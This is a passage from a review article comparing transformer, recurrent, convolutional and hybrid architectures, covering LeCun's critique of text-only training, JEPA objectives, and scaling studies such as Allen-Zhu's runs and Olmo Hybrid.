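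His latest argument is a sum, which IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported on November 30 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes per second arriving through the optic nerves, or 115 terabytes in all. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. (A Chinese transcript of an earlier talk gives 60,000 waking hours, which is more than four years contain, so someone probably misheard "sixteen thousand".)

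Bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, though. Visual input is much more repetitive than text, because what the eye sees barely changes from one moment to the next. Children who are born blind receive only a small fraction of those 115 terabytes and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. Even if the calculation is right, it is an argument against training only on text, and a transformer can also take patches of video as tokens.

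LeCun's argument about predictability is better. In Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. At a computer vision conference in September, he gave the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room, according to the transcript in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, which can't be determined from the current frame. A model that has to predict every pixel therefore uses computation on details that its input doesn't determine.

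As evidence that something is missing, he points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while carmakers have billions of hours of recordings and still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions. No robot can clear a table and load a dishwasher the way a ten-year-old can on the first attempt.

At the RAISE Summit in July, LeCun went further and called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. That is an overstatement. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), a November paper on the kind of model he favours, reports that its method beat language models that developers had extended to take images and then trained on recordings of brain activity during sleep. Those language models still had to be of some use to serve as a baseline.

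In the September talk, LeCun also complained that no reasoning happens while a language model produces a single token. For each token, the input passes once through a fixed stack of layers. He regards chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate text and reads it back, as a way of compensating for this. The complaint is at least partly about architecture, because the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation a single pass can perform.

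### What LeCun would change

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Despite its name, it is mainly a way of training a network. An encoder turns each of two views of the same scene, such as two frames of a video, into a vector, and training adjusts the encoder so that one vector predicts the other. The encoder doesn't have to reproduce the views themselves, so it can ignore details that don't carry over from one to the other.

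In the simplest version, the two vectors should just match. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, analyse a loss of the form

L(f) = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + Ω(f)

where f is the encoder and x and x′ are the two views. With the distance alone, the encoder could cheat by giving every input the vector (0, 0), which would make every distance zero. The term Ω prevents this by forcing the vectors to stay spread out, for example by requiring each entry to have a variance of 1 across the data.

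The best-known example for video is V-JEPA 2, from 2025. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its developers trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan movements for real robot arms without training for the task. On a test of predicting what someone in a kitchen will do next, its recall was 39.7% with five guesses. A million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so a shortage of video can't be the only difference between AI and a child.

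None of this requires giving up transformers. I-JEPA, an earlier model for still images, used a large vision transformer. *LeJEPA* (2025) used the same objective to train both a vision transformer with 0.3 billion parameters and a convolutional network with 0.6 billion. A simple classifier applied to their outputs got 77.1% of ImageNet right with the transformer and 78.5% with the convolutional network. Because the networks differ in size, these results don't show which design is better, but the objective evidently works with both.

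Balestriero and LeCun's experiments are the clearest evidence that LeCun objects to the training objective. They trained a small BERT-style transformer in three ways on the captions of 29,000 photographs, with five captions per photograph. The first method trained the network to produce matching vectors for different captions of the same photograph, the second to produce matching vectors for different fragments of one caption, and the third to predict the next token. They then fitted a single rotation to align the text vectors with the image vectors of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and searched 1,000 captions for the one belonging to each photograph.

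| Training objective | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| Match different captions of one photograph | 24.6% |
| Match fragments of one caption | 13.3% |
| Predict the next token | 11.8% |
| Predict the next token, given two captions of the same photograph | 13.7% |

The network was the same each time, apart from the mask that hides later tokens in next-token prediction, so its architecture can't explain why the first method did twice as well. Balestriero and LeCun think it did better because two people's descriptions of a photograph share the scene but not the wording, while the beginning and end of one caption share both. A network trained on single captions therefore uses part of its vector to record the writer's style.

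That is good evidence about matching text to pictures, but it isn't evidence about writing code or proving theorems. A JEPA encoder also produces vectors, so Balestriero and LeCun needed a language model to write captions from them. Both work at AMI Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result.

### Jones on a field stuck with one design

Jones, who co-founded Sakana AI in Japan after leaving Google, thinks researchers have stopped looking for alternatives because the transformer works so well. He doesn't claim to have found a limit that transformers can't get past. In a November 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he said he was "really worried that we're kind of stuck in this local minimum" (*He Co-Invented the Transformer. Now*, 2025, as quoted in Buteau, *Lessons from Llion Jones*). A local minimum is a point from which every small change makes things worse, even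 though a better solution exists further away.

In VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, the CTO argues that researchers hired for as much as a million dollars a year feel pressure to prove their worth, so they pursue easy results. He wants laboratories to explore more and share what they find, even if they lose a competitive advantage. His argument resembles Hooker's hardware lottery, except that career pressure, rather than the available hardware, shapes which ideas researchers pursue.

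In September 2026, after the debate, Sakana AI (2026) restated the case. The company argues that current systems confidently present false information, do badly in truly novel situations and use a great deal of energy, while brains keep learning and need far less data. It concludes that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. This conclusion is easy to agree with, partly because it leaves open whether the next breakthrough will replace the transformer or just improve its training.

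The field is also less stuck than Jones suggests. Moonshot has replaced about three quarters of the full-attention layers in its largest model with recurrent ones. Jones could fairly answer that this is a small step, since the blocks and most of the training stay the same. His own company is also pursuing mainstream work. In its report on an October symposium, Sakana AI (2026) said it would pretrain its own series of language models and hoped to release the first, a small one, in spring 2027. This doesn't contradict Jones, who has said that plenty of important research remains to be done on current technology.

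### Memory that keeps learning

Kosowski's company, Pathway, complains more specifically in *The Post-Transformer Era* (2026) that transformer-based models don't learn continuously and are "frozen in time, like Groundhog Day". Developers stop changing a model's weights after training. The model can use what a customer tells it within a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Pathway is building a brain-inspired design called Dragon Hatchling that it hopes will keep learning.

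A released model's weights stay frozen because its developers stop training it, not because it uses attention. An LSTM trained once and then released would be just as frozen, and the mathematics of a transformer allows developers to train it further every night on the day's conversations. They have practical reasons not to. Training on new material can make a network worse at what it already does well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that changes every day also needs new safety tests, and a separate set of weights for each customer would take a lot of storage.

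Changing the architecture could still help a model remember earlier conversations. The delta rule in a hybrid model already trains a tiny linear model on incoming text, which serves as a memory, and a designer could try to save that memory and carry it over to the next conversation. But the memory is small, and new entries interfere with old ones. Keeping years of experience would need a much larger memory and a way to decide what to keep, and replacing attention doesn't provide either.

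Pathway's other two complaints, about limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and the growing compute needed for long reasoning, do concern the transformer's architecture. They follow from the key-value cache and from full attention, whose compute grows quadratically with the length of the text. Hybrid models and sliding windows reduce both.

### The case that the architecture isn't the limit

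Kaiser went from Google to OpenAI, and Pathway's event page credits him as a co-inventor of the reasoning models o1 and o3. His work there illustrates the optimists' case. OpenAI trained these models to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer is right. OpenAI hasn't published the layer designs of o1 and o3, but their better reasoning came from a change in training and didn't require a successor to the transformer.

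Reinforcement learning and chain of thought weaken two of LeCun's objections. A model that reasons over 10,000 tokens isn't limited to what one pass through its layers can do. It still writes one token at a time, but training now rewards it for reaching the right answer, which is a different goal from predicting the next word of a human text. LeCun can reply that this training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and that no such program exists for tidying a kitchen.

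Tools help in a similar way. A model that can run a program doesn't need to multiply large numbers inside its layers, and one that can search the web can check a fact. Optimists therefore judge the whole system and think a weakness in the network matters only if the rest of the system can't make up for it with a reasonable amount of resources.

The transformer's record of improving with more data and computation underlies this dispute. Rodriguez (2026), in *Transformers or Not?*, calls such smooth improvement rare and says many ideas in deep learning are clever but "few are industrial". Yet he expects something richer to absorb the transformer, which is roughly what hybrids have begun to do.

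Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on translating with LSTMs and later co-founded OpenAI, takes a less clear position. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thinks an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research begins in 2026. He evidently doesn't think scale alone is enough, but new research could as easily produce a better training method as a better network.

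### The view that different networks converge

Some researchers think architecture is secondary because networks that learn about the same world end up with similar representations of it. The best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from Huh and colleagues, who observed that the representations in vision and language models become more alike as the models grow. If the same holds across architectures, the choice of architecture affects only how quickly a network learns those representations.

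Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of this for JEPAs. Suppose one encoder learns from photographs and another from captions, and each photograph or caption fully determines its scene. If both sets of training pairs link the same scenes, the encoders are solving the same problem, and if that problem has only one solution up to a rotation, they both find it. For example, one encoder might place dogs at (1, 0) and buses at (0, 1), while the other places dogs at (0, 1) and buses at (−1, 0), so a quarter turn of the first gives the second.

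The theorem is about the best possible encoder with unlimited data, so it doesn't mention architecture. Real networks have limited data, and some can't represent the best solution. An LSTM whose memory holds 8,000 numbers can't keep every detail of a long book, however well it is trained. The proof's assumptions therefore exclude most of what people disagree about when they compare architectures.

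The convergence is real but weak. Balestriero and LeCun took each item's ten nearest neighbours according to the image model DINOv2 and counted how many were also among its ten nearest according to a text model. The average was 1.5 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and 1.8 for a text JEPA with 109 million, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. *Platonic Reasoning* finds that a JEPA of this size, trained on Wikipedia, beats language models of up to 284 billion parameters.

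The comparison with Qwen isn't quite fair, because the 109-million-parameter JEPA in the October paper was trained on descriptions of web images, most of them generated by a program from the images themselves, and its training data indicated which descriptions belonged together. In a more informative comparison, on the same texts, next-token prediction needed 900 million training samples to reach the level that the JEPA reached with 21.6 million, which is 42 times as many samples, or 14 times as many tokens. The choice of objective therefore makes a large difference to how quickly a network learns from the same data.

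### Questions that could settle it

| Complaint | Mainly about | Would a recurrent network avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text doesn't teach how the physical world works | Objective and data | No |
| No reasoning within a single token | Wiring, though chain of thought helps | Partly, since its state builds up step by step |
| Long inputs and long reasoning cost too much | Wiring | Yes, but with a fixed-size memory |
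| Weights stay frozen after release | Training and deployment | No |
| Models state false things confidently | Objective and system | Probably not |
| Researchers explore too few designs | Incentives | Not applicable |

Replacing the transformer would not resolve most of these complaints. Researchers can test how much architecture matters by training different designs on the same data, with the same amount of computation and equally careful tuning. If the designs converge, the differences between their results should be small and should shrink as the models grow. Large differences would mean that architecture deserves more of the field's attention, as Jones believes.

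Hybrids are a test of whether the field is in a local minimum. If they clearly outperform full attention at the largest scales, developers had overlooked a better design very similar to the one they were using. If hybrids only save memory, the standard design was already good, at least compared with similar designs.

Theorists have also proved that transformers can't do certain tasks in a single pass. These proofs support the critics only if chain of thought and tools can't get around the limits with a practical amount of computation.

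The record of current systems affects each critic's case differently. A spectacular mathematical proof by a language model is evidence against Sakana AI's claim that current systems do badly in novel situations. It does little to refute LeCun, who already grants that language models are good at programming and mathematics. To refute him, someone would need to show that training mainly on tokens can produce a robot that handles an unfamiliar kitchen.

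## Whether architecture matters when compute, data and tuning are equal

When researchers give two architectures the same data and equally careful tuning, they can measure how much computation each needs to reach the same score. They call the ratio the compute-equivalent gain. If an LSTM needs 800 units of computation to reach a score that a transformer reaches with 100, the transformer's gain is 8.

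### LSTMs against transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. They trained each design at 11 sizes, trying eight learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) at each size. They measured the loss, the logarithm of perplexity; lower is better.

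Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues put this part at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the training computation in FLOP.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls. Ten times as much computation removes 19% of the avoidable loss for the modern transformer but only 14% for the LSTM, so the gap widens as compute budgets grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extending the fitted lines to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

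With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget nearly doubles the transformer's advantage, so a developer could not always make up for it by using eight times as much compute. Because the advantage is smaller at small scales, a laboratory that can only afford small experiments might test a design as good as the transformer and see little reason to switch.

Later improvements to the transformer, such as new position encodings and normalisation, barely changed the exponent. Four of them together saved only about a quarter of the computation at the easier target. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 budgets and got a 3,360-fold total gain from all the improvements they considered. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

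The LSTM in this comparison was weak, though. It had a single layer, while the translation systems of 2014 to 2016 had four to eight. Gundlach and colleagues also tested two layers, which did worse at every size, but their networks were tiny. The widest LSTM had about 19.3 million parameters in the table that stores a vector for each vocabulary entry, and only 1.2 million in the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had 16 layers and about 16 million parameters outside its table. Training also carried the LSTM's error signal back only 32 tokens. On the other hand, the short sequences helped the LSTM by leaving out the later tokens of long passages, where Kaplan and colleagues had found it weakest.

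The larger figures are extrapolations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. On the fitted line, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the harder target, so even the figure of 29 probably relies on extending the line. The figure of 77 requires extending it to roughly two hundred times the compute of the largest run. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, keeping the curve fixed at a measured point, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860.

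They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, and that some earlier studies found little difference in exponents between architectures. The best-supported figure is therefore the smallest, which is 7.9 from the fitted lines and 5.9 from the individual training curves. Transformers' advantage probably grows with scale, but any estimate of its size at modern levels of compute is close to a guess.

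### Why one study seems to give both 7 and 60

Gundlach and colleagues compare their figure of 77 with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). But that paper's own estimate is 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

The 60 is almost certainly a rounded 61, which Ho and colleagues quote from an earlier study by Hernandez and Brown. That study found that the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less computation than a 2014 sequence-to-sequence model, an LSTM without attention, to translate English into French equally well. The figure therefore covers three years of progress, including the addition of attention to recurrent networks, and is weak evidence about the effect of removing the recurrence.

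Ho and colleagues derived the figure of 7.2 from results they collected for about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, rather than by training matched pairs of models. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date, then added a single factor for being a transformer. That factor lowered the predicted loss by 4.6%, and they calculated how much extra computation would have had the same effect.

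The formula used by Ho and colleagues has a single factor for architecture, so it can't show an advantage that grows much with scale. It gives a gain of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352 at about 10²². The two studies agree fairly well for small models but differ by a factor of about fifty for large ones. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with changing exponents, which fitted their data about as well, so their data can't rule out a growing advantage. Training a deeper, well-tuned LSTM with a much larger budget would be a better test, but it would be very slow because an LSTM's steps must run one after another.

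### Convolutional networks with modern training

Vision researchers have tested more closely whether old training methods make an old design look bad. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started with ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and changed it step by step to resemble Swin-T, a vision transformer that restricts attention to small windows. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, does not use attention.

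| Change | ImageNet accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
| Modern training recipe | 78.8% |
| Computation spread differently across stages | 79.4% |
| Image cut into 4 × 4 patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Separate filter for each channel, in a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle, with 7 × 7 filters | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |

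The last step took the network past Swin-T with similar computation per image. The training recipe, which used more varied distortions of the images and 300 passes through the data instead of 90, accounted for 2.7 of the 5.3 points. Anyone who compared a new transformer with the published ResNet score would have credited attention with a gain that came partly from training.

This comparison favours convolution in one way, because Liu and colleagues kept the changes that helped on ImageNet and had a good transformer to copy from, while Swin-T got no such revisions. ImageNet is also small, and the case for vision transformers had always been that they do better with much more data.

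Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that claim in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They pretrained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

| Network | Design | Pretraining, TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
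| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

So convolutional networks can make good use of billions of images. But Smith and colleagues didn't train the transformers. They took those scores from earlier papers, which used a 3-billion-image version of the dataset, and estimated the core-hours from the models' training speed. They had also optimised NFNets for the TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, they estimate that the largest NFNet would need 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints 250, evidently by mistake), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14. Which design needs fewer core-hours therefore depends on the chip, as Hooker's hardware lottery would predict.

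*ViTamin* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) later used the same training scheme to teach ViTs, ConvNeXts and CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention, to match pictures with their captions. The networks then classified ImageNet photographs without training on its labels. The scores below are for networks trained on 1.28 billion image–text pairs. Most are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

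| Design | About 85 million parameters | About 300 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| CoAtNet | 68.5% | 71.3% |

The ViT improved the most with size, and its lead over ConvNeXt grew from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The large CoAtNet used so much memory that it had to train with smaller batches than the others, which may have lowered its score. These gaps are small compared with the effect of data. Training on ten times as many pairs raised the smaller ViT's score from 45.8% to 65.6%.

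*nnFoundation* reports the same pattern in medical scans. Enlarging the ViT from 205 to 674 million parameters helped substantially, but enlarging the convolutional network from 102 to 696 million gave no consistent benefit. The researchers therefore kept the large ViT and the small convolutional network as their final models.

For smaller, specialised tasks, results depend on the task and the pretraining. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), ConvNeXt consistently beat a ViT on adult chest X-rays when all the weights were fine-tuned, and won five of six comparisons when only a small set of added weights was trained. An earlier study attributed a similar lead on microscope images of cells to convolution, but *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) traces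 much of that lead to pretraining. A small pretrained convolutional network beat a much larger one of the same family trained from scratch. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), VMamba, which uses linear recurrent layers, was competitive at answering questions about pictures and best at locating objects in them, with the same number of image tokens as its rivals.

### Modern recurrent networks at larger scale

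Recurrent networks can do more now than the LSTM of the 1990s could. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 2-style transformer with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that stores its memory in a matrix and trains in parallel. The 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget tested, up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP.

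When xLSTM and transformer models were each the best size for their compute budget, models with the same number of parameters had about the same loss. xLSTM did better on the same budget because its recurrent layers needed less computation than attention, so the network could be larger. This suggests that the old LSTM's poor scaling came from its particular design, not from recurrence in general.

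Beck and colleagues include some of xLSTM's developers, and they adapted the training recipe for both designs from one made for xLSTM. The transformer used full attention in every layer, which requires the most compute for the 8,192-token sequences used in most of the runs. The larger problem is that loss is an average over all tokens, so two models can have the same loss while being good at different things.

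### Allen-Zhu's 64 training runs

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) contains the most informative comparison of transformers with linear recurrent models. It covers 64 language models trained from scratch at Meta, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Most were trained on 1 trillion tokens of filtered web text, and a few on 2 trillion. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000.

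The recurrent models were Mamba2, gated linear attention (GLA), and Gated DeltaNet. GLA's memory fades, and it adds each new item without the delta rule's correction. Allen-Zhu gave all three the same memory size and division of parameters, and trained every model at its two or three best learning rates. The plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, so the baseline was strong.

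In an earlier instalment, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu compared such designs at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic studies. Most of the differences were indistinguishable from random variation between runs. They became measurable in the new study, which used at least ten times as many tokens. It also used better data, and Allen-Zhu can't tell which change was responsible.

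The clearest difference came from Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

where h is a token's vector and the w's are learned weights. This is a short convolution, like the ones in Kimi K3, but it appears at up to four places in every layer.

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again. To predict "Lovelace", the model has to find what followed the first "Ada". The mask stops the vector for the first "Ada" from containing anything about the next word, so the model has to copy "Ada" into the vector for "Lovelace", where a later layer can find it. A Canon layer does this copying directly, so attention doesn't have to.

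In every setting, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them on an average of 13 standard benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the plain transformer's final score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4, not counting the compute used by the extra layers, which added less than 0.1% to the parameter count. The Canon models also used a different position encoding, so the gain can't be attributed to the Canon layers alone. The extra layers initially made training steps about 13% slower, though Allen-Zhu later reduced the slowdown to between 2% and 3% in tests on another model.

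Canon layers also narrowed the gap between two recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and GLA. Gated DeltaNet beat GLA at every size without them, by up to 1.1 points, but adding them to both models brought their average scores within 0.3 points of each other and made their training losses nearly identical. On standard benchmarks, the delta rule may therefore help mainly by making the last few tokens easier to access, which a convolution can also do with little compute.

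These are some of the results at 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Transformer with Canon | 67.7 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| Mamba2 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| GLA with Canon | 68.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet with Canon | 68.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 |

The first two columns favor a recurrent model, but even the plain transformer beat all the recurrent models in the last column, which covers questions whose answers are in a passage supplied with the question.

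### Retrieving a fact from 500 tokens back

To measure that weakness directly, Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences that each gave a person's year of birth, spread them through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. At 8 billion parameters, the models got the following percentages right:

| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Recurrent models |
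|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1 | at least 99.1 |
| 500 | at least 99.5 | 94.9 to 98.2 |
| 2,000 | above 97 | at most 68.2 |
| 4,000 | 94.6 with Canon | at most 50.2 |

At 500 tokens, the large recurrent models were a little unreliable, and the worst of the 1.3-billion-parameter ones got only 72.5%. The failure is much clearer at 2,000 tokens, about three pages of text. One Gated DeltaNet run beat a transformer run by 67.9 to 67.1 on the standard benchmarks, but on this test it got 68.2% right and the transformer got 98.2%.

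A lack of memory doesn't explain this well, because each recurrent layer in the 8-billion-parameter models can store about a million numbers, far more than five names and dates need. Allen-Zhu thinks the difficulty is in learning what to keep. The question comes last, so a recurrent model has to keep the birth years in memory while it processes hundreds of other tokens. A transformer keeps every token and can search for the right one after processing the question. If the difficulty is in learning, much longer training might help the recurrent models, and Allen-Zhu doesn't rule that out.

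A popular retrieval test doesn't reveal the trouble recurrent models have keeping details that don't stand out. It hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text, and at 500 tokens every model in the study scored at least 99.4%. A recurrent model can easily learn to keep such a conspicuous sentence, unlike a birth year in ordinary prose.

Plain transformers, in turn, do poorly on text longer than they saw in training. With 5,000 unrelated tokens, beyond their training length of 4,096, they got at most 2.6% right, and the best recurrent models beat them. Canon layers and the changed position encoding raised the transformers' accuracy to between 26.7% and 70.2%.

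Allen-Zhu concludes that recurrent layers are good at tasks that rely on knowledge stored in the weights, and attention is good at looking things up in the input. That fits the design of hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid, which combine the two, though the 64 runs include no hybrids.

### Questions that take two steps

Allen-Zhu also tested whether the models could combine two facts. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, then matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. It could find the answer by looking up the matching person and then that person's birth year, without writing out a chain of thought first.

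The whole prompt is about 100 tokens long. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and nearly every model scored within five percentage points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Some separate hybrid models didn't do the task reliably either.

This does not show a limit on all language models. The models tested were small by current standards and had not been trained to answer questions or to reason, and the better results at 8 billion parameters suggest that the ability was starting to appear. With a chain of thought, a model could write down the matching person's name first, which would split the task into two one-step questions. All the models handled one-step questions well in short prompts.

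When almost every model is guessing, their equal scores don't show which design would learn the skill faster. Allen-Zhu instead trains models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial data full of examples of the skill. These runs cost 100 to 1,000 times less, and they had predicted both the benefit of Canon layers and the retrieval problem. A weakness of the method is that whoever designs the artificial tasks also decides which skills count. Allen-Zhu designed the tasks, the Canon layers and the improved versions of the recurrent models, so it would help if other teams repeated the work.

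### What equal scores can show

Two designs can tie because they are equally good or because the experiment is too small to separate them. One way to tell is to check whether the same experiment detects a difference that is known to exist. The comparison at 100 billion tokens did not detect the benefit of Canon layers, but Allen-Zhu's larger runs did, with a gain of 0.8 points at 8 billion parameters. The close scores of transformers and recurrent models in the larger runs are therefore good evidence that how a network moves information between tokens matters little for knowledge stored in the weights.

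Perplexity scores are poor evidence about less common skills. Suppose one token in 200 depends on a fact stated much earlier, and a transformer gives the right token a probability of 0.98 while a recurrent model gives it 0.5. The loss on those tokens differs by 0.67, but the difference averaged over all tokens is only 0.0034, enough to raise perplexity from 9.20 to 9.23. The recurrent model could make up for that by predicting the other 199 tokens slightly better. Someone who asks it about a clause much earlier in a contract would still get the wrong answer half the time.

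Unequal scores need the same care, as ResNet-50 showed when a new training recipe alone raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

Transformers and modern recurrent models differ little on standard benchmarks, and the gap in retrieval across 500 tokens shrinks as models grow. But across 2,000 tokens, the best recurrent model was still about 30 points behind the transformer at 8 billion parameters. The gap between ViTs and ConvNeXts grew slightly with size. A developer choosing between designs should therefore test them on the skills the system will need, at the text lengths it will handle.

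## Whether hybrid models beat full-attention transformers at scale

Allen-Zhu's 64 runs did not include hybrids, although developers now build them. Ai2 and Moonshot each trained a hybrid and a closely matched transformer, and both found the hybrid better overall. MiniMax, which had released very large hybrids, went back to full attention because it thought hybrids were worse at reasoning.

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

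Merrill and colleagues started from Olmo 3 7B, a transformer in which three of every four layers use a 4,096-token sliding window. They replaced the windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent layer, and kept the full-attention layers. Gated DeltaNet needs extra weights, so they cut the number of heads per layer from 32 to 30. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

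The hybrid reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer tokens, and the same loss on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with 35% fewer. Both models used about the same compute per token, so Olmo 3 needed about 2.0 times as much compute to reach the same MMLU score and 1.5 times as much to reach the same loss. The 1.5 figure is probably the better guide, because loss is averaged over far more predictions than an MMLU score.

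The hybrid didn't win everywhere. The table gives scores after pretraining and again after mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
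| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After mid-training, the hybrid slightly led in code and general question answering, where it had trailed before. But Ai2 had also doubled the batch size and merged two separate mid-training runs, a step it had also used for its 32-billion-parameter transformer. These changes may explain some of the improvement.

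### Long texts and the sliding-window baseline

RULER is a set of artificial tasks, such as finding hidden items, that researchers can make as long as they like. Before running it, Ai2 trained both models further on long texts. It used YaRN, which stretches the position encoding, on both models. It also tried DroPE on the hybrid alone. DroPE removes the position encoding, so the hybrid then has none, like Kimi K3.

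| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3, YaRN | Hybrid, YaRN | Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues emphasise the 14-point lead at 64,000 tokens, but it shrinks to 6 points when both models use YaRN. Position handling can make a large difference by itself. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) reports that hybrids performed better on texts longer than their training texts when their linear layers were also limited in how far back they could reach.

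The first row is the most revealing. A text of 4,000 tokens fits inside Olmo 3's window, so every layer can look at all of it and the model works like a full-attention transformer. At that length it beats the hybrid by 3 points. The hybrid pulls ahead only once the text is too long for the window. These results therefore show that Gated DeltaNet is a better companion for full attention than a 4,096-token window is, and they leave open how the hybrid would do against full attention in every layer. (The MMLU result suffers less from this problem, since an exam question and a few examples normally fit inside the window.)

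### Whether the advantage grows

To find out how the designs scale, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, each with five amounts of data. They fitted the results to

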